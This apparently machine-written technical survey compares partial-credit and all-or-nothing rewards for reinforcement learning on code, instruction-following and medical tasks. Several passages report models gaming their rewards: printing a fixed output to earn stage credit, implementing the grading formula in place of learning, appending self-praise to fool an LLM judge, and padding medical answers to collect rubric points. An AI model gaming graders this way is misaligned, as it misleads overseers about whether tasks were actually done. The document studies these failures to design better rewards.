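Recalculating the weights added 0.1 seconds to each training step, less than 0.02% of the total time. A learned reward model can also give dense scores, but the one that Wang, Liu and colleagues tried did worse than VeRPO when the model had one attempt per problem. With several attempts per problem, training with the reward model collapsed after about 190 steps.

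### Counting tests up to the first failure

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, take a simpler approach that needs no estimate of difficulty. They run the tests in order and count how many the program passes before its first failure. If it passes k of T tests, the reward is

(k/T)²

A program that gets halfway earns 0.25 and one that gets 90% of the way earns 0.81. Their linear version gives k/T.

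Squaring moves the reward part of the way back toward all-or-nothing. Suppose that in a group of eight, four programs get through 30% of the tests, three get through 60% and one passes them all. GRPO's advantages are:

| Share of tests before the first failure | Linear | Squared | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (four programs) | −0.85 | −0.74 | −0.38 |
| 60% (three programs) | +0.43 | +0.19 | −0.38 |
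| 100% (one program) | +2.13 | +2.39 | +2.65 |

Under the squared reward, the three programs that pass 60% of the tests get a combined upward push about a quarter as large as the correct program's, compared with 60% as large under the linear reward.

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-2507 with each reward on the same data. The last two columns show results when an agent lets the model revise its program up to 16 times:

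| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | v5 with agent | v6 with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.65 | 55.21 | 71.29 | 62.07 |
| Strict | 64.22 | 55.36 | 70.55 | 61.43 |
| Linear | 68.23 | 59.86 | 74.03 | 65.07 |
| Squared | 70.40 | 61.57 | 75.97 | 67.82 |

The strict reward hardly improved the model, and scores with the agent fell slightly. In Li and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, the pass-rate reward was at most slightly better than the strict reward at pass@1 and was worse at pass@16.

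The training data probably explains part of the difference. Of about 8,700 prompts, some 2,700 showed the model a program it had written and a test the program had failed, then asked for a better program. Another 1,100 asked it to recheck a wrong program without saying it was wrong. So more than four in ten prompts started from a failed program. Fu and colleagues kept only 40% of the failed programs they could have used for rechecking, because successful corrections were rare and the groups gave weak comparisons. With only eight samples per prompt, a strict reward must have given every sample the same score in many of these groups.

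Squared credit beats linear credit by about two points in three of the columns and just under three in the last. Since identical strict runs in *Agnostics* differed by as much as three points, a repeat could shrink that lead considerably. The gap of about six points between squared and strict credit is more convincing.

Counting up to the first failure also makes the reward depend on the order of the tests. With 20 tests, a program that fails only the last one scores 0.90, and one that fails only the first scores 0. The slow program for the grid problem, which passed 84% of its tests, would score 0.71 if the large grids came last and almost 0 if they came first. The formula discourages shallow solutions only if the later tests are harder.

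### Credit for parsing, running and printing

If a model rarely passes even one test, the pass rate is usually 0 as well. Some developers therefore reward the stages a program reaches before it gives a right answer. In Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, the ladder is:

| What the program does | Score |
|---|---|
| Doesn't parse | 0 |
| Parses as valid Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
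| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

Sijwali and Saha designed it after looking at how programs failed on APPS+, a set of competitive programming problems. In about 60% of failures the program printed the wrong output, and in about 25% it printed nothing, sometimes because it computed the answer but left out the print statement. A strict reward gives that small mistake the same score as a syntax error.

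The ladder is even easier to exploit than the 0.2 in *Agnostics*, because a program that prints "0" gets at least 0.6. Suppose an honest attempt passes everything with probability p, crashes with probability c for a score of 0.2, and otherwise prints a wrong answer for 0.6. Its expected score is 0.6 + 0.4 × (p − c), so the fixed string wins whenever p is less than c. That is four times the threshold in *Agnostics*. (Credit for passing some of the tests would make honest attempts more attractive.)

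There is very little evidence that the ladder helps. Sijwali and Saha trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with PPO and evaluated it on 20 prompts. The best version wrote valid Python for 60% of them, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, but passed at least one test on only one prompt. Two other PPO versions wrote valid Python less often than the starting model, at 15% and 25%. Sijwali and Saha did not train a model with a strict reward for comparison, which they list as future work. The average rewards also don't fit the ladder. The total reward includes 0.4 for code without security warnings, which every program received, so a model with 60% valid programs should average at least 0.47, but they report 0.41.

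#### Agents that train their own models

Giving credit for each completed stage makes more sense when a single attempt involves many steps. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025), a model writes a program that must load a data set, train a machine-learning model on it and save predictions. The natural reward is the accuracy of the predictions, but under it a program that fails while saving them scores no higher than one that can't open the data.

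A program that produces valid predictions gets its score, generally between −1 and 1. Any other program gets −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it completes, such as importing libraries, loading data, and building and training a model. A frozen copy of the original language model inserts print statements into the program to mark these stages, and the system looks for the printed lines in the output. If the model in training wrote these statements itself, it could earn the credit by printing "loaded data" without loading anything.

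The reward values are a second safeguard. Completing five stages raises a failed program's reward from −10 to −9.5, while a valid program might score 0.6. Even if every failed attempt at the full task scored −10, attempting it would have a higher expected reward than a guaranteed −9.5 as long as it succeeded more than 5% of the time.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on one task at a time and compared runs with and without stage credit on three tasks. Scores rose faster with stage credit. On a plant disease task, one run without it never produced a valid solution, which they say happened more often without stage credit. But they had chosen 12 tasks on which the untrained model produced at least one valid solution in 128 samples, so the experiment shows that stage credit speeds up learning when successes are rare, but doesn't test whether it helps when there are none.

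A model can also exploit a reward based only on the final score. On a task to pick out the phrase that conveys a tweet's sentiment, the model learned to skip machine learning. Its program implemented the evaluation formula and searched each test tweet for the best-scoring phrase.

In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tie partial credit to results instead of stages. They generate small artificial tasks and run several increasingly sophisticated baseline methods on each one. The baselines' scores become milestones, and an agent earns more reward as the score of its predictions on hidden test data passes each one. An agent can't earn this credit by printing the right words. The trained models won between 20% and 67% more medals on a benchmark of Kaggle competitions than models with supervised training. That comparison tests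 the whole method, including tasks that run 13 times faster, so it doesn't show how much the milestones contributed.

### How rare is too rare for a strict reward?

Sijwali and Saha motivate their ladder with the share of APPS+ programs that passed every test: 14.3% for a DeepSeek model, 7.6% for CodeLlama and 1.3% for StarCoder2. If all problems were equally hard, 71%, 47% and 10% of groups of eight, respectively, would contain both passing and failing programs. Only StarCoder2 would clearly have too few of these groups, and 80% of its programs didn't parse. Supervised training on valid Python would fix this more directly than a reward for parsing.

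A strict reward can also work from a much lower starting point. In *Agnostics*, before training, Qwen3-4B wrote a correct Fortran program for the training problems only 0.09% of the time, even with Fortran tips in the prompt. At that rate, with 128 programs sampled per step, a correct one appeared about once every nine steps, and the reward was 0 for the first several steps. After one pass through the data, the model solved 15% of the LiveCodeBench problems in Fortran, up from almost none. It produced 11,400 correct programs over the whole run, compared with 158 from the same number of samples by the untrained model.

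It probably helped that the groups were large and that all the problems required the same missing skill, writing valid Fortran, much as the puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe* shared one trick. The same training did not improve two smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, possibly because the problems were too difficult for them.

### What developers choose, and why

Wang, Liu and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both describe the strict reward as the usual choice for programming problems. Published recipes differ mainly in which failure they try to prevent. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues kept the strict reward because their models exploited the alternatives. Mistral's *Magistral* also kept it, after using the pass rate as the reward produced a slightly weaker model. Xiaomi's *MiMo* instead gives more credit for harder tests.

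*SETA* (2026), an open recipe for command-line agents, uses the pass rate as its reward because all-or-nothing rewards are sparse. It adds 0.2 for passing every test, so with ten tests, the last one to be passed is worth 0.3 and each of the others 0.1. Partial credit raised the share of tasks with varied rewards from 49% to 86%. More varied rewards don't guarantee a better model, as *Beyond Binary* showed with the plain pass rate.

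*SETA* tries to make partial scores meaningful by changing the tests instead of their weights. Each test must check a goal stated in the task's instructions, and *SETA* removes tests that enforce unstated conventions or optional behaviour. An agent that passes eight out of ten tests has then done most of what the user asked for, whereas a program for a programming puzzle can pass eight out of ten with a method that will never solve the problem.

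## Instructions with many requirements: all criteria or a fraction of them

A response can meet most of a user's requirements and still not be what the user asked for. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, give the example of someone who wants a guide to hiking in the Ozarks, a highland region of the central United States. An expert turned the request into seven yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the guide recommend five to eight hikes?
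2. Does each section have the trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header?
3. Do one to three short paragraphs follow the header?
4. Do the hikes run from shortest to longest in time?
5. Does each section end with the time the hike takes?
6. Is the time in hours and minutes?
7. Have new trails replaced two from an earlier draft?

One response meets six of the seven requirements but fails the other because its headers are in plain bold. An all-or-nothing reward gives it 0, while a fractional reward gives it 6/7, or about 0.86. In training, a language model acts as the verifier, using a rubric that lists the requirements as questions for it to answer.

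### Llama 4 Maverick under three rewards

He and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with the all-or-nothing reward, with the fractional reward, and with an equal blend of the two, which would give the hiking guide 0.43. They tested the models on their own benchmark, AdvancedIF, which has 1,645 prompts and an average of six to ten criteria per prompt, depending on the category. The scores are percentages of responses that meet every criterion:

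| Reward | Single-turn requests | Multi-turn context | System prompts | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Equal blend | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

(Multi-turn prompts depend on earlier messages, and system prompts are standing instructions that come before the conversation.)

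As in the comparisons on code, partial credit did not produce the better model on average. The all-or-nothing reward led by 4.5 points when every category was weighted equally, and by 2.0 when every prompt was. But partial credit was eight points ahead on multi-turn context, the largest category.

The table also seems to contain errors. The blend's three category scores average 52.8, but the table lists the average as 55.7. Its single-turn score is also 55.7, so one of the two entries may be a copying mistake. If the listed average is right, the single-turn score should be 64.3.

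The fractional row is also odd because it is the only one with a higher score on multi-turn context than on single-turn requests, where the trained model scores 11 points below the untrained one. If those two entries were swapped by accident, correcting them would leave the average unchanged and put the all-or-nothing reward ahead in every category. The swap is only a guess, but the possibility is a reason not to base a theory on the 64.4.

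The benchmark also favours the all-or-nothing reward, because neither gives credit for improving a response from meeting three of seven requirements to meeting six, which a fractional reward encourages. He and colleagues don't report the share of individual criteria that each trained model met, so the fractional reward may have done better by that measure.

Plenty of responses probably earned the all-or-nothing reward, because the untrained model already met every criterion on about half of the benchmark's prompts. At that rate, if all prompts were equally hard, 99% of groups of eight responses would contain both successes and failures.

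### What a wrong verdict does to each score

He and colleagues suggest that the fractional reward may be noisier because the verifier can misjudge individual criteria. But the all-or-nothing reward uses the same verdicts, and a single wrong one can change it from 1 to 0. In training, they added two criteria to every rubric, so the hiking guide would need nine favourable verdicts for full marks. If each verdict is 95% reliable and errors are independent, a perfect guide gets full marks only 63% of the time (0.95^9), while its average fractional score is 0.95.

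What matters for training is how often errors change the comparison between two responses. With the same nine verdicts:

| Two responses to the same prompt | Result | All-or-nothing | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect, one with a single failure | Perfect one scores higher | 61% | 71% |
| | Tie | 38% | 23% |
| | Flawed one scores higher | 1% | 6% |
| Both with a single failure | Scores differ | 6% | 51% |
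| Both perfect | Scores differ | 47% | 51% |

Scoring by the fraction of criteria met ranks the perfect response first more often than the all-or-nothing reward does, but it also gets the order wrong more often. Its main weakness is that it gives two equally flawed responses different scores half the time. GRPO would magnify these meaningless differences by dividing by the standard deviation. The noise explanation is therefore plausible for prompts on which most responses fail at least one criterion, but much less plausible for prompts on which most responses are perfect.

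The verifier's reliability is hard to estimate. He and colleagues fine-tuned it on human judgments, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. The OpenAI model that grades the benchmark, o3-mini, scored 0.723. An F1 doesn't convert directly into an error rate, but 95% is probably too high an estimate. At 90%, a perfect guide would get full marks only 39% of the time. The verifier also answers all of a rubric's questions in one call, so its errors may not be independent.

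A model also generated the training rubrics, which matched experts' rubrics with an F1 of 0.790. If a rubric includes a requirement the user never gave, a response that does everything the user asked can score 0 under the strict reward but lose only a fraction of a point under the fractional reward.

#### Credit for what isn't there

Judges also err consistently toward giving credit. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses to medical prompts, each of which had earned credit for some criterion, and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the rubric requires the model to ask where a patient lives, and the judge gives credit to a response that only mentions that guidelines differ by region.

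Such errors can also inflate the strict score. If a judge overlooked missing content 82% of the time, independently for each criterion, a response that omitted three requirements would pass all three checks 55% of the time. Fan and Yoon reduce this risk by having the judge score each criterion on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it, then using the lowest of the three scores. Their full method, which also revises the rubrics during training, raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test on medical research questions, by 6 to 20 points over training with a fixed judge.

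Llama 4 Maverick learned to exploit its judge more directly, by adding self-praise such as "all instructions are followed". In a set of number jokes for kindergarteners, it followed each joke with a note on which requirements the joke met. The two extra criteria, added because of this problem, require a response to contain no odd material, such as long self-evaluations, and to end in a complete sentence. Failing either one reduces the score to zero under the all-or-nothing reward, but would remove only a ninth of the full score under a fractional reward with nine criteria.

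He et al. say that the extra criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. Fine-tuning the judge also helped. With the original judge, when asked for a party invitation with exactly five exclamation marks, the model wrote the invitation, miscounted the marks, and rewrote it over and over.

### The same comparison on three smaller models

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) repeats the comparison on models with three to seven billion parameters, using groups of eight responses. The training data is 16,000 prompts from *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), each with more than five requirements. Code checks requirements such as length, and a language model judges the rest.

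The table shows the average percentage of responses that met every requirement on four benchmarks, including AdvancedIF. In the last two columns, the model also received credit for individual tokens.

| Model | Untrained | All-or-nothing | Fraction | All-or-nothing and tokens | Fraction and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.7 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 53.3 | 51.1 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
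| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3 | 50.6 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 51.0 |

Without token credit, the all-or-nothing reward did better than the fractional reward in nine of the twelve pairings of model and benchmark. Its advantage doesn't come only from benchmarks that count perfect responses. Three of the benchmarks report the share of individual requirements met, which is what the fractional reward measures, and the all-or-nothing reward led in six of the nine comparisons on these benchmarks. However, many of the gaps are under a point, and much of the Llama gap comes from an unstable run in which accuracy dropped sharply under the fractional reward.

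Here too, failures cluster in the same responses. Untrained Qwen3-4B met 79% of AdvancedIF's criteria. With about 7.6 criteria per prompt, 17% of responses would meet all of them if criteria failed independently, but 44% did.

### When nearly right responses crowd out right ones

A fractional reward can hold a model back even when every verdict is correct. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that training can stall for an arbitrarily long time around mediocre outputs. In a simplified model where each output has its own adjustable score, the push on an output's score is

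push = probability × (reward − average reward)

A common output with a slightly better than average reward can therefore get a larger push than a rare perfect one. Suppose a model writes perfect hiking guides 5% of the time, guides that meet six requirements 60% of the time, and guides that meet three 35% of the time. The average fractional reward is 5/7. If each kind of guide counts as a single output, the pushes are:

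| Requirements met | Probability | Push under the fraction | Push under all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 5% | +0.014 | +0.048 |
| Six | 60% | +0.086 | −0.030 |
| Three | 35% | −0.100 | −0.018 |

The fractional reward pushes six times as strongly toward nearly right guides as toward perfect ones, while the all-or-nothing reward pushes only toward perfect guides. Shang and colleagues conclude that partial credit can hurt when the starting model is noticeably more likely to be partly right than fully right.

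The theory uses exact averages over all possible outputs, so it doesn't account for how often a small sample contains no success. With a 5% success rate, only 34% of groups of eight would contain a perfect guide, and a model trained with the all-or-nothing reward would learn nothing from the rest. Which reward works better then depends on whether learning from fewer groups does more harm than being drawn toward nearly right answers.

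### Finer credit without a plain average

The fraction met also can't show which requirement a response failed. A guide with the wrong headers and a guide with the wrong time format both score 6/7, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, a separate model estimates how relevant each token is to each requirement, from 0 to 1. The method makes the estimate negative if the response fails the requirement. It then subtracts the mean over the response's tokens and divides by their standard deviation. It averages each token's values over all requirements, multiplies by 0.5, and adds the result to the ordinary advantage.

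Suppose a 200-token response breaks one of five requirements by using a banned word that takes up two tokens. If only those two tokens are relevant to the ban, the broken requirement adds about −1.0 to the advantage of each and about +0.01 to that of every other token. If the response's ordinary advantage is −1, the combined advantage is about −2.0 for each token of the banned word and −0.99 for every other token, so training discourages the banned word about twice as strongly as the rest of the response. Since the token credit doesn't depend on other responses, it can also guide training when every response in the group fails.

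Some rules can't be tied to particular words. If a response must be entirely in capitals, for example, every token is equally relevant, so the credit cancels. In practice, the estimates may differ slightly between tokens, and dividing by their small standard deviation would magnify those differences.

Token credit raised the average score for every model under both rewards, by 1.4 to 4.7 points, and increased computing time by 8.5%. The gain depends on finding the right tokens. With random token weights, Qwen3-4B scored 70.4% on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, compared with 83.0% under the all-or-nothing reward alone.

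Zhang and colleagues keep the all-or-nothing reward but change the instruction. If a hiking guide meets every requirement except the one for its header, their method deletes that requirement from the prompt and trains on the same guide as a success. The original prompt and guide stay in the data as a failure. The model can then learn that the guide satisfies the shortened prompt but not the original, though neither example shows it how to write the correct header.

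Another option is to give partial credit without letting it outweigh a fully met requirement. *ScopeIF* (2026) scores how badly a response breaks each requirement, so if the limit is eight hikes, a guide with nine could score higher than one with twenty. These scores separate responses that meet the same number of requirements, but meeting one more requirement always raises the reward more than partial credit can.

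### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Rubrics can also make the reward for a reasoning problem less sparse. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on about 10,000 questions from science, finance and other fields. Their rubrics contain factual criteria for intermediate and final results, and process criteria for the reasoning. A response scores 1 if it meets every factual criterion, and otherwise the weighted share of all criteria that it meets.

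| Training | Qwen2.5-3B average | Qwen2.5-7B average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 44.6 |
| Final answer right or wrong | 42.9 | 52.3 |
| Rubric reward | 43.6 | 53.7 |
| Rubric reward and guided rewriting | 45.5 | 55.8 |

The rubric reward by itself adds 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. More than half of the full method's gain comes from guided rewriting. If none of the first seven responses meets every criterion, the model receives its best attempt and the criteria that attempt failed, then writes an eighth response, which can give the group its first success.

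The comparison favours finer credit, but it doesn't directly test fractional against all-or-nothing scoring on the same checks. The simpler reward checks only the final answer, while the rubric reward uses more information and a different verifier. The rubric reward also keeps an all-or-nothing element, since meeting every factual criterion earns full marks regardless of the process criteria.

### Criteria that must hold together

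Counting each requirement separately does the most harm when one matters far more than the others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies this in medical advice, where rubrics often have 20 to 30 criteria. Under a weighted sum, a model can fail to refer someone to hospital and make up the lost points with general advice. After this kind of training, Qwen3-4B answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters. Its response failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

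The proposed remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model before training to sort the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the response meets all its criteria and avoids the failure specified for that group, such as delaying urgent care. The reward is the sum of the weights earned, so it is all-or-nothing within a group and fractional across groups.

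If a group has weight share W, and each of its criteria holds independently, the value of improving criterion i is

W × (chance that all the other criteria in the group hold)

With 30 equally weighted criteria, a plain sum gives 1/30, or 0.033, for each one met. If the criteria are instead scored in all-or-nothing groups of ten, meeting one adds 0.13 on average when each of the other nine is independently met 90% of the time, but less than 0.001 when each is met half the time. Meeting the easy criteria in a group that will very likely fail therefore adds almost nothing to the reward.

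The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each medical case, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
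| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One group for all criteria | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall rating using the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered nearly nine points of appropriateness. Response length alone doesn't explain the difference, because halving the limit under the weighted sum recovered only about one point.

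Putting all criteria in one group makes the reward fully all-or-nothing. Under this reward, 63% to 66% of the groups of eight responses received identical rewards. Appropriateness was still as high as with ProRubric, but coverage was 1.5 points lower, possibly because so many groups of responses gave no signal. Partial credit within each group of criteria worked as well as requiring all of them, and so did a single rating from 1 to 10. The evidence against adding up separate criteria is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular all-or-nothing rule.

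All the trained models in the table remain far below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so extra material can earn points. Its responses averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Supervised fine-tuning on good example responses reached 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric, but lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points.

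The weighted sum did better on ResearchQA, where a good answer covers many aspects of a research question. It scored 62.9 with the 4B model, compared with 61.1 for ProRubric, and was also slightly ahead with the 8B model.

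## Hard problems on which every sample fails

An all-or-nothing reward can't improve a model on a task it never solves, however long the training lasts. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, deliberately chose such a task. Plain reinforcement learning and three more elaborate methods all failed on it. The model learned the task only when the training data also included easier versions of it.

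### A path that the model never found

The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several branches lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections between numbered nodes and names the centre and the tip of one branch. The model must write the path between them. With three branches and paths of three nodes, the answer might be 4, 2, 7. The hard version has ten branches and paths of ten nodes, and only the exact path scores 1.

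Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved a hard graph. Picking a branch at random and copying it out correctly would succeed one time in ten, so the model evidently had trouble following a branch as well as choosing one.

Dr. GRPO, the plain method, had no gradient to work with. VinePPO gives credit to individual steps of reasoning. The model finishes the solution several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, and the step's credit is the change in the success rate. If every attempt fails from both points, the credit is zero. Prakash and Buvanesh drew more attempts and trained about five times as long, without a single success. *RewardFlow* (2026), a method for agents, passes credit back from successful endings through a graph of visited states, so the credit it passes back is also zero everywhere when there is no successful ending.

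Another method, Rewarding Progress, has a different model (the prover) finish the solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that could already solve hard graphs about 65% and 85% of the time. Between 50% and 60% of steps then earned some credit, but the model in training still never found a path, and its responses often decayed into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers worked too differently from the model. A step may help a prover that can search a graph without helping a model that can't.

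The last method rewards the model if at least one of N responses is right, which should encourage variety. But its penalty on wrong responses grows very large when the model nearly always fails, and the model again ended up repeating characters. A strong KL penalty prevented the repetition, but the model still produced no correct responses.

Prakash and Buvanesh wrote their own versions of several of these methods because the original code wasn't available, so some of the failures could come from their implementations. However, all four methods learned to solve graphs with three branches and paths of three nodes, where the model's success rate started at about 20%.

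### Which easier graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to Dr. GRPO and mixed easier graphs with the hard ones in equal proportions:

| Easier graphs in the mixture | Average training reward | Did the model learn the hard graphs? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| 2 branches, paths of 5 nodes | Levelled off near 0.5 | No |
| 5 branches, paths of 2 nodes | Levelled off near 0.5 | No |
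| 5 branches, paths of 5 nodes | – | Yes, about 85% correct |
| All three kinds | Reached 1.0 | Yes |

A reward of 0.5 means the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. With two-branch graphs, it learned to look at two branches and then commit to an answer, which fails when there are ten. With two-node paths, it learned to look up the destination in the list of connections but never learned to follow a branch and turn back. Like the hard graphs, graphs with five branches and paths of five nodes require the model to follow a branch and return to try another.

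Most of the transfer doesn't depend on the hard graphs. The prover with 65% accuracy was trained only on the five-by-five graphs. At that success rate, 88% of groups of five on hard graphs would be mixed, so the hard graphs can then provide a learning signal of their own.

A simple calculation shows how training on an easier problem can have such a large effect. Suppose the model traces every branch before answering, and gets each link right with the same probability. There are 20 links to trace in a five-by-five graph and 90 in a ten-by-ten graph:

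| Chance that each link is right | Five-by-five graph solved | Ten-by-ten graph solved |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.008% |
| 99% | 82% | 40% |

When the model traces each link with 90% accuracy, it solves only one hard graph in 13,000, but nearly half of the groups of five on the easier graphs are mixed. Training on those groups can improve its accuracy per link, and at 99% it can solve the hard graphs too. Prakash and Buvanesh explain the transfer similarly. Once the model has learned skills such as tracing a branch to its end, it only has to find the right combination of them, which is a much smaller search than finding the right sequence of tokens.

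They recommend adding every easier version available, since it is hard to know in advance which will help. The mixture of all three kinds partly supports this. It shows that including graphs that are too easy does no harm, but it also contained the five-by-five graphs, so it doesn't show that a varied mixture would work without graphs of the right difficulty.

Sun and colleagues found similar selectivity with the programming puzzles from *RL Grokking Recipe*. In the target puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts a tape if it contains a certain sequence of colours. They first trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty. Training on puzzles about recognizing other colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target, but training on puzzles that involve reading the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers left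 the model stuck at a low success rate. Easier problems need to share a method with the hard ones, which an average difficulty score doesn't measure.

The graph experiment covers only one small model and one artificial task, as Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) acknowledge in a blog post about it. (They also mention that supervised training on a stronger model's solutions gave the model its first successes, but they excluded this option from the comparison.) Results from ordinary maths training suggest that the effect is more general. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the share of problems for which a model never produced a right answer. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it was 21.8% with the untrained model and 1.3% over a GRPO run. For the weaker Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 56.9% and 40.2%. A problem provides no training signal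 until the model first solves it, so training on the other problems must have made many of these solvable.

### Very rare success and no success

For a 90% chance of at least one success on a problem with success probability p, the number of samples has to be

n = log(0.1) / log(1 − p)

| Success probability p | Samples for a 90% chance of one success | In groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 3 |
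| 1% | 230 | 29 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 288 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 2,879 |
| 0 | No number is enough | – |

Even after 128 failures in a row, p, the chance that a single sample succeeds, could be as high as 2.3%, because a problem with that p would produce such a run 5% of the time.

p is hardly ever exactly 0, because a language model gives every possible next token some probability and so could in principle write any answer. The exceptions come from the set-up, such as a length limit too short for any solution, a sampling rule that removes unlikely tokens, or a faulty test that no program can pass. Neither more samples nor better training will help in those cases, so they are worth ruling out first.

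When the success rate p is small but not negligible, the developer can simply draw more samples for the same problem. *DAPO*'s resampling doesn't do this, because it replaces an all-wrong problem with a different one. When p is one in a million, more samples are useless in practice, and the developer has to raise p another way or get a training update from the failures.

### Penalizing every failure equally

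An all-wrong group contains only one fact, which is that these particular responses failed. The simplest way to use it is to compare each score with a fixed reference instead of the group's average. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, set the advantage to

A = 2r − 1

so that a right response always gets +1 and a wrong one always gets −1. In an all-wrong group, training makes every response less likely.

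This can help because probabilities add up to 1. Making wrong responses less likely makes other responses more likely, and some of those may be right. Nie and colleagues prove that the expected update from all-wrong groups is proportional to

(1 − p)^(G − 1) × ∇p

where ∇p is the direction that raises the success probability fastest. The same direction raises pass@G.

However, the useful part of the update comes from ∇p, which equals p times the average gradient of the right responses. When p is 0.1%, that part is tiny, but the noise from which wrong responses were sampled does not shrink. The probability taken from those responses goes mostly to other wrong responses. When p is 0, the useful part vanishes. A fixed reference adds no information about where a right answer might be.

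Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps, and compared the fixed reference with the usual group mean and standard deviation:

| Test | Untrained | Group mean | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, groups of 4 | 25.5% | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K, groups of 8 | 25.5% | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| 200 GSM8K questions, sampled answers of up to 512 tokens | 81.4% | 85.3% | 93.2% |
| MATH-500, groups of 8 | – | 32.3% | 29.3% |

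The 45-point gain in the top row may reflect shorter or correctly formatted answers rather than a new ability to solve hard problems. The untrained model already solved 81% of the questions under the more generous test in the third row. In training, answers were limited to 256 tokens, and the checker looked for the final answer after a special marker. All-wrong groups made up 55% of the groups in one logged run with the group mean, but many of the failures were probably right answers that ran out of space or lacked the marker. When most failures share a fault such as excessive length, penalizing all of them can fix it, because nearly any change is an improvement.

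The other results fit this reading. The gain shrank to four points with groups of eight and to eight points under the generous test. The fixed reference did slightly worse on MATH-500, where its three runs scored 43%, 21% and 23%. Qwen3.5-2B started and ended at 17.4%.

A lower reference value may reduce the noise. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, estimate a problem's success rate as (c + 1)/(n + 2) after c successes in n attempts. After eight failures the estimate is 0.1. With that estimate as the reference, each failure falls 0.1 below it instead of 1.

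### Using the model's uncertainty

Equal penalties also apply to the correct parts of a failed response. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu and colleagues had a language model check each step of answers to 500 MATH problems, without telling it whether the final answer was right. It marked 51.5% of the steps in the wrong answers as correct.

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, vary the penalty from token to token. Their method, RL-ZVP, uses entropy, which measures how undecided the model was about the next token. If H_t is the entropy at token t, H_max is the highest entropy in the response and α is a constant, the advantage in a uniform group is

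- α × H_t if every response is right
- −α × (H_max − H_t) if every response is wrong

If the maximum token entropy in a failed response is 2, a token with an entropy of 0.1 gets −1.9α, and the most uncertain token gets no penalty. Le and colleagues reason that uncertain tokens tend to mark points where a solution could branch, so the model should stay free to explore from them.

The added information comes from the model itself and does not measure correctness. In a failed solution, the model may have been most confident about a correct sum or a routine phrase, which would then receive the largest penalty.

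Le and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on maths and tested them on six benchmarks. The table averages their accuracy:

| Method | Samples used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Standard number | 31.1% | 49.9% |
| Resampling until groups are mixed | Standard number | 30.6% | 35.1% |
| Resampling until groups are mixed | 3 to 5 times as many | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| RL-ZVP | Standard number | 33.9% | 55.1% |

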